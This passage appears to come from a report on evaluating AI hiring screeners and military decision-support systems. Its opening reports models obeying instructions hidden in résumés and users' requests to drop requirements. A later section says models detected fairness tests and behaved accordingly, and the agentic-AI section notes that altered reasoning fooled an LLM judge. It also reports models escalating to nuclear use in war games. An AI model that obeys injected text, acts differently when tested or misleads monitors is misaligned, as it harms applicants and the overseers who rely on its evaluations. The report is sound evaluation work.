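The best protections brought compliance with instructions in the résumé below 6 per cent, but their effect varied by model. A warning to treat the résumé as evidence and not as instructions was enough for GPT-OSS-120B. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the instructions even when the software also marked the résumé text as untrusted.

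Employees can manipulate a screener too. Without instructions on what users could change, the models complied 65 per cent of the time when an ordinary user asked them to drop a requirement and shortlist someone. Explicit permission rules cut this to 6 per cent, and also marking the user's text as a request cut it to about 1 per cent. A screener that refuses every such request would also fail, because a firm may want to let a senior manager make exceptions.

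Reading the model's explanation is a poor way to detect manipulation. In all 93 cases where manipulation reversed a decision, the explanation also contained a new error, such as listing a missing qualification as present. The explanation would often match the decision, so a recruiter would be more likely to find the problem by comparing the explanation with the résumé.

### Applications that AI helped to write

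Many applicants now use AI to write their applications, and a screener may favour its own style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had several models rewrite them. Most of the larger models favoured their own version over the human one, and the measured bias was 67 to 82 per cent after controlling for quality. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

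Self-preference may not always have so large an effect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference outside hiring and attributed about 90 per cent of the measured effect, on average, to models' uncertainty about hard cases. Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini did not necessarily judge résumés from their own model more accurately.

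The effect also shrinks when a screener has the CV as well as the cover letter. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of those models score them out of ten. When the scoring models were given only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained an average of 0.45 points. When they were also given the CV, the largest average gain was 0.12 points. Scores for strong and moderate candidates differed by about 2.25 points when based on CVs alone.

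Small differences still matter near a cut-off. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates ranked below weaker ones because of their letters. Letters from small models that run free on a laptop did worst, so applicants who don't pay for AI may lose out. The study included no human-written letters, so it doesn't show whether people who write their own are at a disadvantage.

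Employers can reduce the models' bias toward AI-written résumés with little effort. Xu and colleagues cut it by 17 to 63 per cent by telling the models to ignore who or what wrote a résumé, or by combining the models' votes with those of smaller models. Giving less weight to cover letters would probably help too.

### Impact ratios, and why a lottery would pass

The usual bias audit compares how often a screener selects people from different groups. If it passes 30 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women, the impact ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73. Under the "four-fifths" guideline in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but the ratio alone cannot prove or rule out discrimination.

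*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The standard test divides the gap by its expected random variation, and a result of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. At the rates above, the result is about 1.3 with 100 men and 100 women, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. With 1,000 of each, the result is about 4.1, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

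A screener that picked applicants by lottery would pass this audit. If it selected 25 per cent of applicants at random, men and women would have the same chance, so the expected impact ratio would be 1. But it would be useless, because a qualified welder would be no more likely to be selected than someone who had never welded.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested 13 versions of eight free AI services with fictitious résumés. The fast version of Grok gave every racial and gender group exactly the same average score for two of the three jobs, which looks perfectly fair. But for a human resources job, it gave 92 points to a human resources manager, 92 to a call-centre manager with a degree in graphic design, and 89 to a finance manager. ChatGPT's fast version gave the same three applicants 83, 61 and 24. An audit should therefore test validity first, because equal scores mean little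 if the software can't tell applicants apart.

Averaging across jobs can also hide a problem. In an invented example, 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Job B | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

The combined figure passes, although Job A fails badly. Bommasani and colleagues found this pattern in 4 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games from the vendor pymetrics, whose models used the results to recommend applicants. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6 per cent of the positions the researchers could analyse, the ratio for Black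 applicants was below four-fifths by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model, and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race.

The same data are evidence that one vendor's software can shut people out of many jobs. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than expected by chance.

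An impact ratio can't show why groups' results differ. In Eightfold's comparison, the software removed names and other personal details from the résumés, yet eight of the nine language models had an impact ratio below four-fifths for at least one racial group. The models may have picked up proxies for race, or the groups in this sample may have differed in relevant experience. To separate these explanations, auditors need applicants who differ only in the trait being tested.

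### Swapping the names

In a paired audit, researchers submit the same application under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this method to test 14 models with about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

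GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, roughly the gap that a large field experiment found among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results were weak enough to be chance, given the number of models tested. The table shows six of the models. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, is the share of pairs in which the two names got different answers.

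| Model | Release | Gap in percentage points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1 towards White names | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.6 towards Black names | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.0 towards Black names | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | No clear gap | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.6 towards Black names | 5.9% |

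The bias also reversed for sex. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias overcorrected and then improved. This is plausible, but a single model represents the older generation, so the evidence for a change over time is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

A paired audit can detect bias that an impact ratio would miss. All of the racial gaps would pass the four-fifths guideline. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap, selected about 40.5 per cent of White names and 43.5 per cent of Black names, a ratio of 0.93.

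A screener that shows no average gap between races can also make arbitrary decisions. GPT-OSS-120B gave different answers in about one pair in nine, but the differences favoured each race almost equally often, so they cancelled out on average. Some of the differences may come from random variation between runs rather than from the names, but in either case an applicant lost an interview for no good reason.

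Other studies find different patterns, partly because the researchers asked different questions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the male version a higher estimate on average, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview.

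The résumés in this study differed in wording as well as name and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers used the same descriptions for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the wording. A gap caused by wording is still a problem for real applicants if men and women tend to describe themselves differently.

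Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable demographic gap in five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic trait. Roy and colleagues found that being last helped, so an employer has to test the order effect on its own system.

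Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in the usual paired audit. When they showed models identical applications side by side under different names, the models almost always detected the fairness test and ranked everyone equally. The models may behave differently with real applicants, whose applications are never identical. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and very few models then described the task as a fairness test unless the question suggested it.

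On current evidence, the best recent models show little or no average bias in response to names. But names are a weak signal, and most of these studies did not test age or disability, which are central to the claims against Workday. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames associated with caste, yet GPT-OSS-120B scored two otherwise identical résumés 55 and 78. An employer should test its own configuration for each type of job and check the score differences between individual pairs of résumés as well as the average.

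### What the law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

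The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low one, although the number might help someone sue under other laws. It does not require a test of validity, so a screener that picked applicants at random would satisfy it. It also does not require any analysis of age or disability.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

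State laws rely more on notice and general bans on discrimination than on audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that results in discrimination against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups. It also requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new version focuses on notice, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance to have a person review them. Connecticut also passed a law in 2026 that phases in notice requirements for automated hiring tools and prevents employers from using the software as a defence against a discrimination claim.

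The European Union's AI Act goes further on reliability by classing recruitment software as high-risk, so providers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems.

The US federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue on those grounds, as Derek Mobley has, but they no longer have the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records.

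## Testing weapons decision support before and during use

Military testers have an advantage over employers because they can set up tests with known answers. If they park 20 dummy launchers and 50 lorries on a range, they know exactly what the software should find. But they can't recreate a whole war, with an enemy who adapts and staff who are tired after weeks of night shifts. They therefore test in stages, starting with the data and ending with users operating the complete system.

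The table shows which faults each stage can reveal in a system such as Maven. The last column applies the stages to an outdated target record, like the one that reportedly led to the Minab strike.

| Stage | What testers measure | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses | Would it expose an outdated record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model checks | Share of labels and records that match reality | Wrong labels, missing climates, old entries | Broken links between programs | Yes, if testers compare records with recent evidence |
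| Component tests | Misses and false alarms in each condition | Poor recognition in snow, overconfidence | Errors that arrive from other systems | No |
| Integration tests | Whether data arrive complete, correct and on time | Lost corrections, mixed-up track numbers | Users who misread a correct screen | Only if someone had recorded the change somewhere |
| Operational tests | How often crews reach the right decision, and how fast | Rushed approvals, ignored alerts | Rare failures, and anything the exercise leaves out | Yes, if testers plant outdated records |
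| Retests after updates | Whether old test cases still get the right answer | Damage from the update | Changes in the world | Only if the passage of time also triggers a retest |

### Data and model checks

An image recogniser learns from pictures that people have labelled, so testers start by relabelling a sample to see how many were wrong. They also count the pictures from each type of terrain, season and sensor. A model trained on 50,000 desert images and 200 snowy ones will probably do badly in snow, and testers can predict this before running it.

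Testers must also keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. Suppose a drone takes 100 pictures of one launcher in a minute, and engineers use 80 for training and 20 for testing. The model can score well on the 20 because they show the same scene as the training pictures. Testers avoid this by reserving all the pictures from certain places and dates for testing.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence rating was 90 per cent, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

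The same kind of check works on a target database. If analysts compare 200 randomly chosen records with recent evidence and find that 10 no longer describe the site, about 5 per cent of the database is probably out of date. In a database of 10,000 records, that would be about 500. Commanders can use the sample to estimate how many records are outdated, but it identifies only 10 of them, so staff still have to recheck each target before a strike. Such a sample might well have missed the school at Minab, but Central Command could still have learned from it not to rely on old entries.

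### Component tests and Maven's accuracy

Developmental tests check whether a system and its parts meet their specifications. Engineers test a recogniser by running it on images whose contents they know and counting misses and false alarms separately for each condition.

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, they show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The developers have had at least two years since those tests to improve the models. Accounts of Maven's use in Iran give numbers of users and targets but no newer accuracy figure, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much it has improved.

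The figures also omit what an assessor most needs to know: how many errors were misses and how many were false alarms, how the analysts scored in bad weather, and how fast the analysts and the software worked. Suppose an analyst has time to examine 100 images that each contain a launcher, and identifies 84 of the launchers. In the same time, software that is right 60 per cent of the time examines 1,000 such images and identifies 600. If it only missed the other 400, it has still found far more launchers than the analyst. If it labelled those 400 as civilian lorries and also marked real lorries as launchers, someone must correct the errors before anyone fires.

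Camouflage also causes problems for other systems. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the same reporter in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the enemy hides them. His estimate concerns different software and does not come from a controlled test, but it suggests that tests on uncovered vehicles at a range will overstate how well targeting works in combat.

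Engineers should test the software's confidence scores as well as its labels. They group the labels by stated confidence and check what share of each group is right. If labels marked 90 per cent confident are right nine times in ten, analysts can concentrate on the doubtful ones. With a program like the Air Force's, the same habit would lead them to accept mostly wrong labels. Abstention, in which the software refers low-confidence cases to a person, has the same weakness because wrong labels with high confidence scores aren't referred.

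Even a perfect recogniser would not have corrected the outdated record at Minab, because its task is to find vehicles and equipment.

### Integration tests

Engineers next connect the parts and follow known items through the system. They might enter a dummy vehicle with an identity, a position and a time, and check that these details appear correctly on the user's screen. This can reveal coordinates in the wrong format, a delayed feed that shows a lorry where it was ten minutes ago, or reused track numbers, which may have confused the crew of the Vincennes.

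A simple integration test could have exposed part of the Minab failure. Testers would change a dummy site from "barracks" to "school" in one intelligence tool and check whether the change reached the target list. An analyst reportedly noted the real change in an unconnected tool, so a dummy correction entered there would not have reached the list. Testers could also enter a record with an expired review date and check whether the platform warns the user or blocks the target.

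Each new data source creates more combinations to check, so engineers increasingly run these tests on a digital twin, a computer copy of a system that they keep up to date with data from the real one. In a report on defence testing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that Pentagon policy require repeated testing with such tools, early involvement of testers and continuing advice from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, according to GAO. A digital twin can run thousands of cases overnight, but it contains only the connections its builders know about, so if they leave out an old database, none of the simulated tests will include it.

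### Operational tests with real crews

In an operational test, the people who will use the system operate all of it under realistic conditions. Testers measure the team's decisions, because a correct detection helps little if the officer misreads it. This is the first stage at which the Vincennes and Patriot failures could have shown up in full, since both depended on how a hurried crew used the information.

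Testers could build an exercise for Maven with 200 proposed targets, 10 of them wrong. Some of the wrong ones might come from outdated records, and others might be decoys or civilian vehicles near a military convoy. The staff would work at the pace of a real campaign, with only their normal sources. If they approved six of the 10, testers would check the logs to see whether the warning signs had been on the screen. If a satellite image was missing, the system would need a better data feed, but if the image was available and nobody opened it, the staff would need more time or a different procedure.

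Planted errors should reflect the mistakes that happen in war. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents. Experts in that study attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. An exercise that contains only tanks in a desert would not test for misidentification.

Testers can also give similar crews the same exercise without the software. This comparison is the best way to learn whether the software improves decisions or only speeds them up, though it takes many crews to separate the software's effect from differences in the crews' skill.

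Exercises have unavoidable limits. Crews know that nobody will die, and they may look harder for mistakes because they expect testers to have planted some. An exercise lasts days, so it can't show how people check targets after they have already checked thousands. Testers can also learn almost nothing from ten planted errors about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 strikes.

### Retesting after updates

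AI software changes far more often than a missile does. After an update, engineers rerun the stored test cases, which is called regression testing. They need to compare the results on individual cases as well as the total score. If the old version was right on 900 of 1,000 images and the new one is right on 920, the update may have fixed 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones. If all 30 are school buses labelled as missile launchers, the new version is much worse despite its higher score.

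An update can come from someone other than the main developer. After the Pentagon barred Anthropic, test results for Claude were not evidence about Maven's new models, even if the rest of the system stayed the same. A new prompt or data feed can also make earlier test results outdated.

A military needs to retest the system after updates, on fixed dates, and when the system moves to a new region or an enemy changes its tactics. Retesting only after updates would not have helped at Minab, where the record stayed the same after the building changed.

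### Why readiness levels can mislead

Defence officials often summarise a system's progress with Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operations). A system reaches level 7 when a prototype works in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey argue that the scale overstates the readiness of AI, because a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

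The scale describes how far development has gone and was never a measure of reliability. An engine that works in the desert may also fail in the Arctic, but engineers can calculate how cold affects its oil and metal. They have no comparable calculation for how snow will affect a neural network, so they have to test it in snow. The older Maven figures suggest how much this matters, since performance in bad weather was less than half the overall figure.

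Browne and Bailey propose that an AI system must also pass in five areas before use: alignment with commanders' intentions, confidence justified by tests, governance, data readiness and human readiness. These areas cover problems that the old scale leaves out, such as training data that don't represent the mission and operators who trust the software too much. But the proposal has no fixed pass marks, and Browne and Bailey accept that judging alignment depends partly on values, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system. A simpler improvement would be to state the conditions under which a level applies, such as "level 7 in the desert in daylight, against vehicles without camouflage".

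### What US policy requires, and of which systems

The main US policy on testing autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2023 requirements described here apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that a military service buys through a fast-track programme.

Besides testing in realistic conditions, developers must analyse emergent behaviour, meaning unanticipated behaviour of the whole system. They must also show that they can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. After initial operational tests, further changes require testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Any new operating state, such as a new automatic mode, needs its own tests. The responsible service must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that require retesting.

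The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" in the weapon and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. Two programmes could therefore comply while tolerating very different error rates. The directive assigns the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against weapons and equipment. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Weapons that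 do not go through the review must still meet the testing requirements.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or systems such as Maven that the Pentagon does not class as weapons. Yet it counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software points out possible targets to an operator or ranks the ones selected, and Maven does similar work. Oddly, the directive's testing rules therefore apply to such software inside a missile launcher but not to the same software on a headquarters server.

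Maven became a programme of record, a formally established Pentagon programme, in March 2026, which should bring it under the ordinary rules for buying and testing software. However, the Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI does not cover Maven's language model.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by applying the directive to any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would probably include Maven. But the proposal's formal definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without an operator, so officials could still argue that Maven falls outside it because a person orders each strike. Just Security adds that the current definitions also leave unclear where AI agents that plan operations belong. Testing requirements should depend on what a wrong output can cause, so Maven should face tests similar to a weapon's.

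#### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year. The memorandum also calls for testing of all AI that national security agencies adopt, whether or not it is part of a weapon, which would include Maven. It gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard test methods. It sets no tolerable failure rate, and the methods may stay classified.

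The memorandum's first aim is to speed adoption. A week after it appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. Annual reviews could help, because the 2023 text predates wide military use of language models, but these reviews could also let officials remove tests as quickly as they add them.

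Congress has considered putting stronger rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require covered systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses. These records would give testers real cases to add to their exercises. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain that summer whether the Senate version would pass.

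### The Pentagon's independent test office

The Senate draft would rely heavily on the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of embarrassing weapons failures, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The military services run most operational tests, and the office's staff, who don't depend on a programme's success, check them. Under Directive 3000.09, the office approves operational test plans for major programmes and any others on its oversight list, and evaluates whether those weapons met the standards.

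In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half. He argued that it did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. His argument has some merit, because a duplicate review delays equipment that troops may need, but an independent review is useful because it repeats some of a programme's own work.

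A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, concluded that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had lost nearly 100 civilian posts and that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result. This warning concerns possible failures rather than recorded ones, though undocumented failures would be hard to count.

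POGO found that the cuts had also removed 99 programmes from the office's oversight list. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of such programmes. A weapon that leaves the list must still undergo testing, but the independent office no longer has to approve its operational test plan.

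An August letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) cites a 2025 news report that put the budget cut at 80 per cent, while Liang describes a cut of two-thirds in the latest budget request. The figures may refer to different years. Either cut would leave the office much less money to examine AI, which needs more frequent tests than most of the equipment the office was set up to judge.

### Testing agents that plan and act

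An agentic system pursues a goal through many steps, choosing for itself which sources and tools to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" of the agents.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a review from August 2026, Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether existing tests could support such a promise. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, and found eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents.

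| What testers usually assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible actions into types and test an example of each | It combines its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to search |
| Its connections stay fixed | It gains tools or helper agents after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | One step shapes the next, and memory carries over |
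| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Its goal stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events change |
| Parts that work alone will work together | Agents pass each other free text and misunderstand it |
| A person can supervise it | It acts faster than the person can follow |

In one of the review's hypothetical cases, an agent recommends moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also recommends moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would label both "reassign a unit", test one and assume the other was safe. In another case, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sensible alone, but the plans are based on different locations for friendly forces.

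Small error rates also matter more when a task has many steps. If an agent performs each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only 61 per cent of the time. Agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the actual success rate may be higher. Testers can find out whether an agent does this only if they record its steps as well as the final plan.

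Checking every step by hand is slow, and a language model can judge some of the steps instead. But the review cites an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges to sort cases but not to certify a system. They also report that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the measured effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a tester who ran each design once could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

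The main conclusion is that existing evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command". Mature methods could support narrower claims. For example, testers might show that an agent recommends supply routes within a stated area, that separate software blocks it from issuing orders, and that its plans vary by no more than a measured amount between runs. The approval would expire on a set date, and a named official would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

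The review has considerable gaps. It covers public documents, so classified programmes may already use better tests. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. They ran no experiments and mostly inferred the problems from how agents work. Many of the suggested remedies remain untested in military command, and the researchers left methods for testing human supervision to later work. The review is therefore strong evidence that ordinary test results don't automatically carry over to agents, but weak evidence about how often agents would fail in the field. It applies less to the parts of Maven that run in a fixed order than to a system that chooses its own steps.

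### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that advises commanders can fail even if its facts are right, by pushing them towards needless escalation or giving different advice each time they ask the same question. Crootof lists a bias towards escalation among the risks of military AI. Researchers have tested for this bias since 2024 with war games in which models play leaders or advisers in an invented crisis.

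In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns. On every turn, the copies chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models in three situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start. All five tended to escalate, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models launched nuclear weapons. The most extreme was a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely, which makes it unsuitable as an adviser.

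Newer models have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model chose to surrender. Because Payne built the games around a nuclear crisis and put models in command, the figure doesn't measure how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike during ordinary staff work.

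Comparing models with people makes such results easier to interpret. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and were sometimes more aggressive. They also simulated people poorly, since their decisions did not change significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

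Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 foreign-policy scenarios for their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* and tested seven models on them. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. An armed force that switches to another supplier's model may therefore change the advice its officers get, even if both models summarise documents equally well.

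The way the user sets up the task also affects escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter added two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. The result is encouraging for anyone who can control the instructions, but a low escalation rate in one test may not hold under a different prompt.

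Inconsistency may be the more practical problem for a planning staff. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to give advice in their own words rather than choose from a list of actions. They put the same crisis to each model repeatedly and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five gave inconsistent advice, and some of the recommended plans had little or nothing in common.

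Turning down a model's randomness did not solve this. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the randomness did. Two officers who describe the same crisis in slightly different words might therefore take different plans to their commander. Both plans could be reasonable, since a crisis rarely has one right answer, but the commander would be wrong to assume that the software consistently recommends either one.

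None of these experiments tested Maven or another fielded military system. The players had no classified intelligence, and no staff officers questioned the advice before someone acted on it. The researchers also could not establish which decision was correct, and escalation is sometimes the right choice. An armed force could get better evidence by giving its own planning assistant the same crisis many times, with the prompts and documents its officers use. Experienced officers could then compare the advice with plans from a human staff, without knowing which was which.

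## Finding and describing strange failures

Testers can plant only the errors they think of. Some AI mistakes are hard to anticipate because no competent person would make them, they follow no obvious pattern, and the software may report high confidence while making them.

Human mistakes are easier to anticipate than AI mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people tend to err at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit they don't know calculus. A language model, they argue, may be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to fail at calculus, and it will express the same confidence either way. If a recruiter handles 50 difficult applications well, her manager can safely assume she will cope with an easy one, but an AI screener's success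 on the same 50 is weaker evidence about how it will handle the next application.

The essay probably exaggerates how random the errors are. Kim and colleagues found that different language models choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would if their errors were random. A failure that looks strange because people can't predict it can still have a definite cause.

### Four strange failures

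In February 2021, reporters at the German public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting published a test of software from Retorio, a Munich company. The software rated job applicants' personalities from videos. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, it rated one applicant much more conscientious and significantly less neurotic with a bookshelf or art in the background than with a plain background. It rated an actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated another woman less agreeable when her video was darkened. Changing the sound had little effect, although the software supposedly used sound too.

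Retorio replied that such things also count in a normal interview, and a bookshelf may well impress a human interviewer. But an interviewer who watched the same person twice would not conclude that her personality had changed because the furniture had. The reporters tested only a few people, so they showed that irrelevant details could change the scores, but not how many real applicants lost a job as a result.

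The reporter Hilke Schellmann ran another test that year for MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*. She applied for an invented office job, and software from the company Curious Thing interviewed her by phone and gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English. She then answered the same questions by reading out a German Wikipedia article about psychometrics, and the software gave her 6 out of 9 for English. She got the same score when she repeated the exercise.

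A second product, MyInterview, rated the German reading a 73 per cent match for the job, which put her in the top half of the test applicants. Its transcript rendered the German as English nonsense such as "Secure location, mesons the first half gamma". A psychologist working with MyInterview said the algorithm inferred personality traits from her voice, not from what she said. If so, the nonsense didn't affect the score, which is a serious flaw. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology, said that employers can't use intonation as hiring data. Curious Thing's co-founder said nobody had tested its system in German before.

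The cardboard-box case comes from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The programme aimed to give infantry squads AI as "a true partner", according to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019). Engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

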